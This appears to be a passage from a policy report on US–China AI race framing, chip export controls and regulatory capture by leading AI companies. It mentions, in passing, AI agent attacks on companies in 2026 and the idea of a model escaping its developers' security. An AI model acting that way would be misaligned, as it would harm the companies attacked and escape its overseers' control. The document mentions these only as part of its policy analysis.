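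RAND, which the foundation also funded, supplied a second idea. In a 2024 essay, Amodei credited a RAND draft for his "entente strategy", in which a group of allied countries would scale up AI quickly and limit their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could share in the economic benefits if they became democracies. This is good evidence of influence, because the people are named, the funding is known and Amodei acknowledged the draft. The same foundation is also Transformer's main funder.

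Leopold Aschenbrenner went further than any of them in turning a warning into a call to race. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, and in June 2024 he published a long essay series, "Situational Awareness". He thought superintelligence was close and feared that a dictatorship reaching it first could rule indefinitely. He argued that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. His proposals included a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy capacity. Soon afterwards he launched a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

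His argument about a lead is serious, and the model partly supports it, since a team that is far ahead can take more precautions. But a public sprint also encourages the rival to close the gap. Rendall and colleagues add that he assumed both that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory and that the US government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people want.

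In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes Aschenbrenner's predictions as "reportedly" influential in US policy circles. But the evidence that he directly influenced the recommendation is only its timing and similar language, and the language was already common. Altman had made the Manhattan Project comparison in 2017, and Samuel Hammond had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI *safety* in Politico in 2023. The Commission's job is to look for threats from China, so it would probably have raised an alarm about AI anyway. Aschenbrenner and people like him more plausibly influenced its choice of AGI as the goal, since officials had worried about Chinese AI for years before many of them saw AGI as the goal of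 the race.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with "The Most Dangerous Fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he adds that many of the people promoting it stand to gain from investments or looser rules, and that the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Some of the sources that agree with him are not independent, since he co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely on him for much of their account of the race story.

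### Paying influencers to talk about China

Companies and investors have used race framing mostly against safety rules. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare quotes similar advertisements for the moratorium on state AI laws. Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for regulation that would not slow the companies down.

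In 2026 Build American AI, a non-profit and the sister organisation of Leading the Future, ran a social media campaign presenting Chinese AI as a threat. The campaign became public after someone offered money to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. According to her report for *WIRED* that May, quoted in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, told her the goal was to shift public debate subtly. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested topics.

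Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. According to Obsolete, one mocked people who fear AI, while the other wrote as an angry opponent of AI and posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. If the connection is real, some of the extreme talk that makes safety advocates look dangerous came from their opponents.

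OpenAI says that it has given no money or other support to Build American AI or Leading the Future, and that its president's donations were personal. But in June, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI again denied being one.

The campaign's effect on opinion is unknown, and experiments that test race messages on voters are scarce. A good experiment would show a message about China to some randomly chosen people and not to others, then ask everyone the same questions about regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, of seven countries, support for AI regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and that neither political ideology nor trust in government predicted it. The Chinese result is weak evidence against the claim that only Western countries want to restrain AI,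 although Chinese public opinion does not set Chinese policy. Given the divided answers in the Politico poll, a message about China could plausibly reduce support for a slowdown, and it might also raise support for rules against theft or espionage.

Race framing can also discredit critics at home. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that wealthy technology investors have spread the theory that China pays local activists to oppose data centres, despite a lack of evidence. China does seem to have tried to influence the debate online. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that had produced social media posts for a covert campaign against American data centres. OpenAI has an interest in discrediting that opposition. Even if it is right about the accounts, producing fake posts is very different from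 paying residents who are angry about their electricity bills.

### Whether the rivalry would exist anyway

China and the United States would compete over AI even without the influence of analysts, because they are military rivals and AI has obvious military uses. China's 2017 AI plan came before nearly all the safety-minded work on Chinese AI, and American companies were already competing with each other for profit.

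China also has its own aims for AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and urging officials to master high-end chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks". The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

But wanting to lead in AI is different from trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The government has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project on the American model would need. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2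 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This evidence would not reveal secret projects, and Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't get the chips. Still, it fits a country competing hard for economic advantage better than one racing to dominate others through superintelligence.

American talk could change this. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced to race if the story takes hold, and there is at least one hint of this happening. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is a single anecdote, but it describes harm to a cause that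 American safety advocates also support.

Defenders of race language say that it wins votes for measures that safety arguments alone could not pass. Sacks told Transformer that in Washington, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A legislator who isn't worried about losing control of AI might still vote to stop China from stealing an American model, and the security this requires would also make it harder for a model to escape. Advocates can therefore use the argument for a specific rule about theft or misuse. They should be much more careful about saying that America must win, because companies can use that claim against any rule that slows them down, and have done so repeatedly.

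### Pacing and talks in 2026

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to scale up AI as fast as possible. In September 2026 he published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reported that Altman agreed and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". This suggests that people who have promoted a race can change their minds, at least after incidents like the AI agent attacks on other companies that summer.

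President Trump kept his position and dismissed the call for a slowdown. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that America was ahead of China and would stay there, and that whoever wins AI wins. Later that month he said the country would not put on the brakes, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Amodei and Altman had both argued that democracies must reach AGI before China, and when they asked for a slower pace, the president refused on much the same grounds.

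Race framing did not stop the United States and China from talking, however. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. China's own statement described it only as an AI dialogue, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The announcement is evidence against the strongest fear about race framing, that it makes cooperation impossible. But neither government promised to slow down, and rivals can talk while racing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades.

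Each government could also learn something about the other's AI progress through an incident channel. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, that knowledge may calm them. If each thinks the other's success would be as bad as a catastrophe, learning that a rival is close behind could make both speed up.

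## Chip export controls as a disputed case

Chip export controls are the most ambitious AI policy that safety-minded researchers have helped put in place. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Four years later, people with the same worries about advanced AI still disagree about whether the controls have made the world safer. Several think tanks want tighter controls, while Habryka thinks the existing ones intensify the arms race and Muehlhauser saw arguments both ways.

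### Four years of rules and reversals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, had for years restricted sales to individual Chinese companies, such as the telecoms company Huawei in 2019. The October 2022 rule went further by restricting whole classes of chips and tools, whichever Chinese company was buying them.

A year later BIS also barred exports to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. That rule did not expressly mention renting (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Chinese companies could apparently rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad, and chip imports rose in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted importing countries into three tiers (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*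 discusses how it was meant to work). The Trump administration announced that year that it would not enforce the rule.

The new administration also changed its mind about which chips China could buy. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, recounts that the administration blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25%. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026, under which it would review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States.

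Lau and colleagues report that by May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Around 600,000 more H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips and had not let them in.

A scandal changed the politics in late October, when the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials regarded a former executive of Megaspeed as a Chinese asset with close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed is a Singapore company suspected of helping to supply China with restricted chips. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied Nvidia's board. While he was gone, BIS issued a rule on rented chips and Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments to China. According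 to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese firms more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide.

Congress may impose tougher controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would extend controls to toolmakers in allied countries, such as the Dutch company ASML. Nvidia, with White House support, had successfully lobbied against including a similar measure in the 2025 defence bill. The Republican senator Jim Banks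 accused the company of spending $5 million on that effort.

### What the think tanks achieved

The best evidence of researchers' influence concerns the original controls, which *WIRED* traced to Matheny and other officials with links to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Since then, researchers have mostly supplied arguments and estimates from outside government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) has estimated smuggling, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have called for tighter controls. Trump still approved exports of the H200 after months of lobbying by Huang.

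The rule on rented chips came closest to what the researchers had requested. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked for closer checks on the companies that rent chips and their owners, and BIS now expects exporters to obtain records of such checks. But BIS issued the rule 18 days after the *New York Times* story, and BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The researchers may have influenced the rule's content, but the scandal probably determined when it was issued.

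The H200 sales support Karnofsky's warning about giving governments new powers. One administration used its control over chip exports to keep advanced chips from China, and the next used it to charge a fee for their sale. According to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Beijing had gained leverage by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. Still, a weakened control is not necessarily worse than none, since without controls Chinese companies could have bought better chips than the H200 all along.

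### How controls could help or backfire

The safety case for controls is that limiting China's computing power slows its AI development and gives American companies a longer lead, which lets them be more careful. A company that is two years ahead, unlike one that is two weeks ahead, can spend six months testing a model without losing first place. The model by Armstrong and colleagues also supports the link between a longer lead and more caution.

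Critics expect China to adapt to the controls. Chinese chipmakers would gain customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the government would have more reason to subsidise them. Developers with few chips would learn to train good models with less computing power. Critics also expect Beijing to retaliate, each side to add restrictions, and the two governments to become less willing to discuss dangers they share. The controls would then have given the United States a temporary lead but made China more independent and more hostile.

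Export controls could slow China's AI development at first and help it later by pushing the country to make its own chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) argues that the chip shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and protecting themselves against future sanctions. Working toward a domestic chip supply therefore slows China in the short run.

### China's chips

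Most of the available figures come from organisations that favour controls, and nobody can count smuggled or rented chips directly. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) reports the smuggling figures from CNAS and IFP. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* relays IFP's later estimate of China's total and a comparison by the research group Epoch AI of Chinese and American output. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every source it could identify. Analysts express the totals in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak speed and ignore memory and software.

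| What they estimated | Result | Date and method |
|---|---|---|
| China's total computing power | 2.8 million H100-equivalents | April 2026, count of chips by source (ChinaTalk) |
| China's total computing power | 4.6 million, rising to 8.8 million by the end of 2027 | October 2026, estimate and forecast by IFP (ServerNews) |
| Share that China rents abroad | About a fifth of the total and a third of what suits frontier training | November 2026, model (ChinaTalk) |
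| Smuggled chips | 140,000 in 2024 | CNAS estimate (Expansión) |
| Smuggled chips | 276,000 in 2026 | IFP assumption that smugglers take 4% of planned US output (Expansión) |
| Huawei's output | Under 4% of Nvidia's, by computing power | 2026, Epoch AI estimate (ServerNews) |

A second ChinaTalk analysis independently reached 2.8 million by estimating how many chips China's AI services need. This agreement gives limited reassurance because the total depends on what share of chips is assumed to be working. The analysis estimated that China needs at least 558,000 chips, then scaled this up by assuming that only 20% of its chips are working at any moment. Its plausible range for that share, 10% to 30%, would put the total anywhere from 1.9 million to 5.6 million. ChinaTalk also cut its estimate of the rented share from over a third in April to a fifth in November, after building a new model.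 The difference between 2.8 million and 4.6 million may therefore reflect the methods more than six months of growth.

The evidence that Chinese developers depend on American chips is stronger. According to Expansión, Chinese companies' disclosures show that they had trained only two of 22 notable models on Chinese chips by 2025. In November 2026 Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published an analysis of downloadable Chinese models. He found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four developers, who could only have rented or smuggled the chips. These patterns are harder to dismiss than a smuggling estimate because other researchers can check the same files.

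China's own chips are improving, but it makes relatively few of them. BISI estimated that Huawei's best chips have 60% to 70% of the H200's capability and that Huawei produces hundreds of thousands of chips, compared with millions for Nvidia. Epoch AI identifies a shortage of high-speed memory as the main obstacle. Huawei says its next training chip will arrive in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, but the release date is little indication of how many it can make.

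### The gap between American and Chinese models

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, by autumn 2026 the best Chinese models scored about as well across dozens of tests as the best American models had roughly six and a half months earlier, although the United States had about 16 times as much AI computing power.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites IFP's estimate that a sixteenfold advantage in training compute would normally give a 13-month lead, but that Chinese developers close about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have disrupted such efforts. Moonshot, one of the companies they named, denies that its Kimi K3 model owes its gains to distillation.

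These figures give a rough estimate of what further chip controls could achieve. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling counts equally, each is worth a little over three months. If China lost all its rented chips, which are a third of what it can use for frontier training, the American advantage would grow by half, adding about two months to the lead. ChinaTalk's title puts the value of remote access at six months, but that is a lead in computing power, and China's rented capacity is also growing. IFP estimates that stopping distillation would add over six months, so it looks like the better target for anyone who wants a longer lead.

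Other measures show a smaller gap. In March 2026 the top American model scored 1,503 on Arena, which ranks models by users' choices between two answers, and the top Chinese model scored 1,464. With that difference, users would choose the American answer only about 56% of the time. But tests of dangerous abilities matter more for safety policy, because users mostly can't tell which model would be better at breaking into a computer network. A joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 well behind the newest American models in cyber capabilities.

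The rule on rented chips may already be having an effect. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, expected in November, was late and that the restrictions could delay it until 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. The president of the Chinese internet company Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. This testimony from the affected companies is useful, but it comes from the rule's first weeks, and GLM-5.5's delay may have other causes.

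### Costs to American suppliers

The most careful study of what export controls cost American companies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists connected to the Federal Reserve. It examines 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which BIS restricted an American supplier's sales to a Chinese customer. For each of the 156 suppliers affected, it compares the share price over about a month with what market trends would have predicted.

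The suppliers' shares fell by an extra 2.5%, an average loss of $857 million in market value per company and $130 billion in total. Suppliers also stopped selling to many Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, probably because they feared those customers would pass the goods on to restricted ones. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or allied countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell relative to similar companies, but their capital investment did not fall significantly.

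Crosignani and colleagues also found that restricted Chinese companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign suppliers the controls did not cover. They give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to Chinese companies until the Dutch government restricted those sales years later. This supports critics' prediction that China will find other suppliers.

The study is a weaker guide to AI chips, because it covers restrictions on named companies, not the October 2022 rule. It also measures only costs, so it doesn't show whether the security benefits were worth them. AI chips have been scarce since 2022, so Nvidia can often sell other customers the chips it can't sell to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expected the rule on rented chips to cost Nvidia $44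 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the next year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders.

### Retaliation and talks with Beijing

China has retaliated against American trade restrictions before, and its strongest means of doing so is restricting mineral exports. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that after BIS issued the rule on rented chips, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures. But a week later it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which American companies need for chips and military equipment.

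The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that Beijing held back because Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and because Beijing was waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule. Beijing could still retaliate, especially since the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

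So far the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after BIS issued the rule. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's account of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. This weakens the claim that controls close off talks, at least while both leaders want a truce. But the talks might have been more productive without controls. Chinese officials may be less willing to accept limits on AI if they believe the United States will use any pause to pull further ahead.

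### Why the same facts support both sides

Nobody can observe what China would have done without controls. It adopted a national semiconductor policy in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), so its drive for self-supply began long before the 2022 rule, though the controls may have made it more urgent. The United States later offered China the H200, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. A supporter of controls could conclude that China was determined to replace Nvidia whatever the United States did. A critic could reply that Beijing had learned from three years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. Either way, the refusal weakens Huang's argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology.

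The same problem affects the model gap. Supporters can say that China has excellent researchers and would have caught up if it could buy enough chips. Critics can say that four years of controls have produced a lead of only about six months, partly because developers learned to use fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for this in January 2025, when it claimed to have trained a leading model for $6 million. But companies everywhere want cheaper training, so its methods are weak evidence about the controls' effects.

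A longer lead also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it for safety. The host of the 80,000 Hours episode argues that China's dependence on American chips gives the United States room to slow down. David Sacks reached the opposite conclusion while he was Trump's AI adviser, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Amodei and Altman asked for a slower pace in September 2026, and the president refused. Unless companies or the government commit to using part of the lead for precautions, controls may only change who wins a dangerous race.

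The evidence is therefore strongest that controls limit China's computing power, and there is modest evidence that they lengthen the American lead. There is little evidence that the lead has made American companies more careful. As for the possible harms, China's move towards other suppliers is well documented, but it is unclear how much the controls caused it. Escalation has so far been limited.

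### Evidence that would favour each reading

The November 2026 rule offers a better test than the earlier controls because it affects some Chinese companies more than others. According to Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin interviewed, Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres. If their next models fall further behind than those of companies that rent less, the rule is probably the cause. If all the companies fall behind by the same amount, the American effort to block distillation is a more likely explanation. If none do, Chinese developers have found substitutes. The test will work only if BIS enforces the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts it will now that Trump has helped Huang return to Nvidia.

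To judge whether the controls drove China to supply itself, researchers could compare its investment in restricted chips with its investment in similar technology that the United States doesn't restrict. Much faster growth in investment in restricted chips after October 2022 would support the critics, while similar growth in both would suggest that Beijing was following its 2014 plan. The controls would look much more durable if Huawei's output stayed at a few per cent of Nvidia's for several more years than if Chinese developers began to train leading models on Huawei chips.

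Evidence on whether chip controls allow more caution has to come from the United States. Supporters would have a stronger case if American companies delayed a release for safety reasons and said their lead over China made the delay possible, or if Congress required testing on the same grounds. Critics would have a stronger case if officials kept citing the lead as a reason to hurry, or if Beijing left the AI dialogue and blamed chip controls.

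## Rules that favour large companies

Safety rules can hold back small AI companies, even if nobody intends it, because large companies usually find it easier to comply. Advocates who wanted safer AI would then have strengthened the few companies that already control the most powerful systems. With fewer rivals and more money, those companies would also be harder to regulate later.

### How regulation can protect the companies it regulates

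Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning they are about the same for a company of any size. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $2 million a year. A company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends 20%. If each would otherwise keep a tenth of its revenue as profit, the large company's profit falls from $50 million to $48 million. The small company goes from a $1 million profit to a $1 million loss and may have to sell itself, perhaps to the large one.

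Suppose that legislators exempt companies with revenue below $100 million. The small company pays nothing, so the law no longer protects the large one from its competition. But a company whose revenue grows past $100 million then has to pay $2 million, a fifth of its profit. It would need revenue of about $120 million to earn as much as it did just below the threshold, so it may put off growing. With the threshold at $500 million, the same cost would take only 4% of the profit of a company that crosses it, though a higher threshold also exempts more companies. Legislators can reduce the jump in cost further by phasing in the duties.

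Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples of the effects of such costs from the economist Sam Peltzman. Established drug companies can afford the trials that American regulators demand far more easily than small innovators can, and the banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of the market. Peltzman doesn't conclude that these rules were mistakes, since a rule can both make people safer and reduce competition.

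Licences can restrict competition even when complying is cheap. A company that needs a licence can't start until a regulator approves, and the regulator may refuse or take years to decide. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to American air travel, approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Delay also hurts a start-up more than an established company, which can keep selling its existing products while it waits.

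Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. It involves companies' influence over regulation as well as the cost of complying with it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though people now identify the article with the idea. ProMarket, an economics publication from the University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, calls his claim about regulation exaggerated.

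Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the risk of capture is greatest in fast-moving industries with a few rich companies, because officials who know they lack expertise get it from the companies they regulate.

Companies can also benefit from campaigners who don't want to work with them. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) named this kind of alliance. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds to close liquor shops on Sundays, and bootleggers gained from the closures because they sold alcohol illegally. The Baptists supplied the public justification, and the two groups never had to meet. Yandle writes, in a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 5093* (2025), that industry wants protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully designed rule can provide it while seeming to serve only the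 public.

In AI policy, the critics cast safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers.

### What European rules did to competition

The best evidence on how technology rules affect competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics services, that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They mostly kept the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

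The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that a broad rule can help dominant companies without permanently changing a market. Fixed costs probably explain only part of the effect. A website owner worried about legal liability may keep Google and drop a small supplier because Google seems safer.

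*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a harsher effect on small developers. It studied 4.1 million apps on Google's app store and estimated that GDPR caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps had presumably handled personal data carelessly, which the law was meant to prevent, but the fall in new apps is harder to justify.

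The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, however small. Its effects are therefore good evidence about broad AI rules without size thresholds, but poor evidence about rules that cover only a dozen frontier developers.

The EU's AI Act resembles the GDPR more closely, since many of its duties depend on what a system is used for, such as screening job applicants. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It also calculated that a company with revenue of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to put one high-risk system on the market. That is 4% of its revenue, or 40% of its profit if its profit margin is 10%.

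Most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for checking a product. The figures came from a study for the European Commission, which put the set-up cost at €193,000 to €330,000 and the upkeep at about €71,000 a year. After the first year, the same company would therefore pay about 0.7% of its revenue.

Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that critics had treated the worst case as typical. Many companies already did some of what the Act required, and the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to count as high-risk. Both sides' figures were forecasts made before the Act took effect. Going by these figures, the Act could seriously hurt a small company with one high-risk product and no existing procedures, but few companies are in that position.

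### The accusation against AI safety advocates

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license companies building AI above a certain capability level. He added that it should not slow down start-ups or open-source developers. According to Fortune (2024), many people were suspicious anyway, because OpenAI was the market leader and would have had no trouble getting a licence.

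Safety researchers were asking for licences too. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, RAND's Jeff Alstott had written a licensing proposal that April and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, also recommended licensing to Congress, and in September he became a trustee of a body Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. RAND called Matheny financially disinterested. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, included licences in their plan for an AI law.

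The computer scientist Deborah Raji thought that a licensing regime would entrench existing monopolies because only a few companies could meet its demands. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued instead that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help start-ups and independent researchers building less dangerous systems.

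Levine is right about a start-up that makes an app for accountants, but Raji is right about one that wants to compete with OpenAI by training a frontier model. That start-up would need a licence before it had earned anything.

In an essay that June, Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz used Yandle's terms to cast the AI executives who asked for regulation as bootleggers hoping for a government-approved cartel. He had a financial interest too, because his firm invests in start-ups that regulation might burden. It also owned a stake in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, so it stood to profit if the cartel he described came about.

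By 2026 critics were focusing on Anthropic. In a September essay on pacing, Amodei named METR as a suitable group to place evaluators inside AI companies. David Sacks, by then no longer Trump's adviser, accused Amodei of trying to form a cartel and said METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall added that Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, directs money to several of the groups that spread a departing Anthropic researcher's warning about AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claimed that Anthropic and its associates control, in one way or another, every institution that would carry out Amodei's plan.

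Many of the ties are real. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR has received money from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. An evaluator with such ties could be too lenient with Anthropic or too strict with its rivals, and a law should prevent both.

But these ties don't show whether the advocacy serves Anthropic's commercial interests. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any gains from Anthropic into philanthropy, and his foundation had worried about AI risk for years before Anthropic existed. It would be odd for investors seeking profit to fund campaigns to restrict their own company. Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a large consulting firm, as an evaluator. This weakens the claim that every evaluator would come from the same small group, though a contract worth $1 billion over five years gives Accenture a strong reason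 to please Anthropic.

The contract also shows how much an ambitious evaluation scheme could cost. It works out at $200 million a year, which is 40% of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million annually. Embedded evaluators on that scale would be a far bigger barrier to smaller developers than any annual report or audit required by state laws so far.

Whether the cartel charge holds depends on which companies slow down. If only Anthropic and OpenAI did, competitors such as Meta would catch up, eroding their lead. A law that forced every company to slow down could keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei prefers a law because it would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. Covering them makes sense for a safety rule, but it would also benefit whichever companies are ahead.

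### How AI companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts how the industry might capture regulation. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and foundations. None of the interviewees worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. By the paper's definition, capture occurs only if industry influence causes a policy that harms the public interest. That policy can be a rule that keeps out competitors, a weak rule, or no rule at all.

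Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three doubted that AI companies were yet trying to build barriers to entry, and another said that such barriers were irrelevant when training a model cost a billion dollars. A rule that cost $2 million a year, for example, would add 0.2% to the cost of training such a model.

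The experts also described how companies influence policy. In 15 interviews they mentioned agenda-setting, such as presenting regulation as a threat to America's position against China, and in 13 they mentioned direct advocacy. In 10 they mentioned influence over academics, for example through funding or access to computing power. Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

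The sample was small, and the interviews took place before legislators fought over a major AI safety bill. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, which had faced accusations of helping large AI companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They searched news coverage of major AI events for 27 established patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. The industry's most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which is an argument for weaker rules. The count is generous because it includes companies breaking or stretching copyright and labour law, which is not capture in the usual sense.

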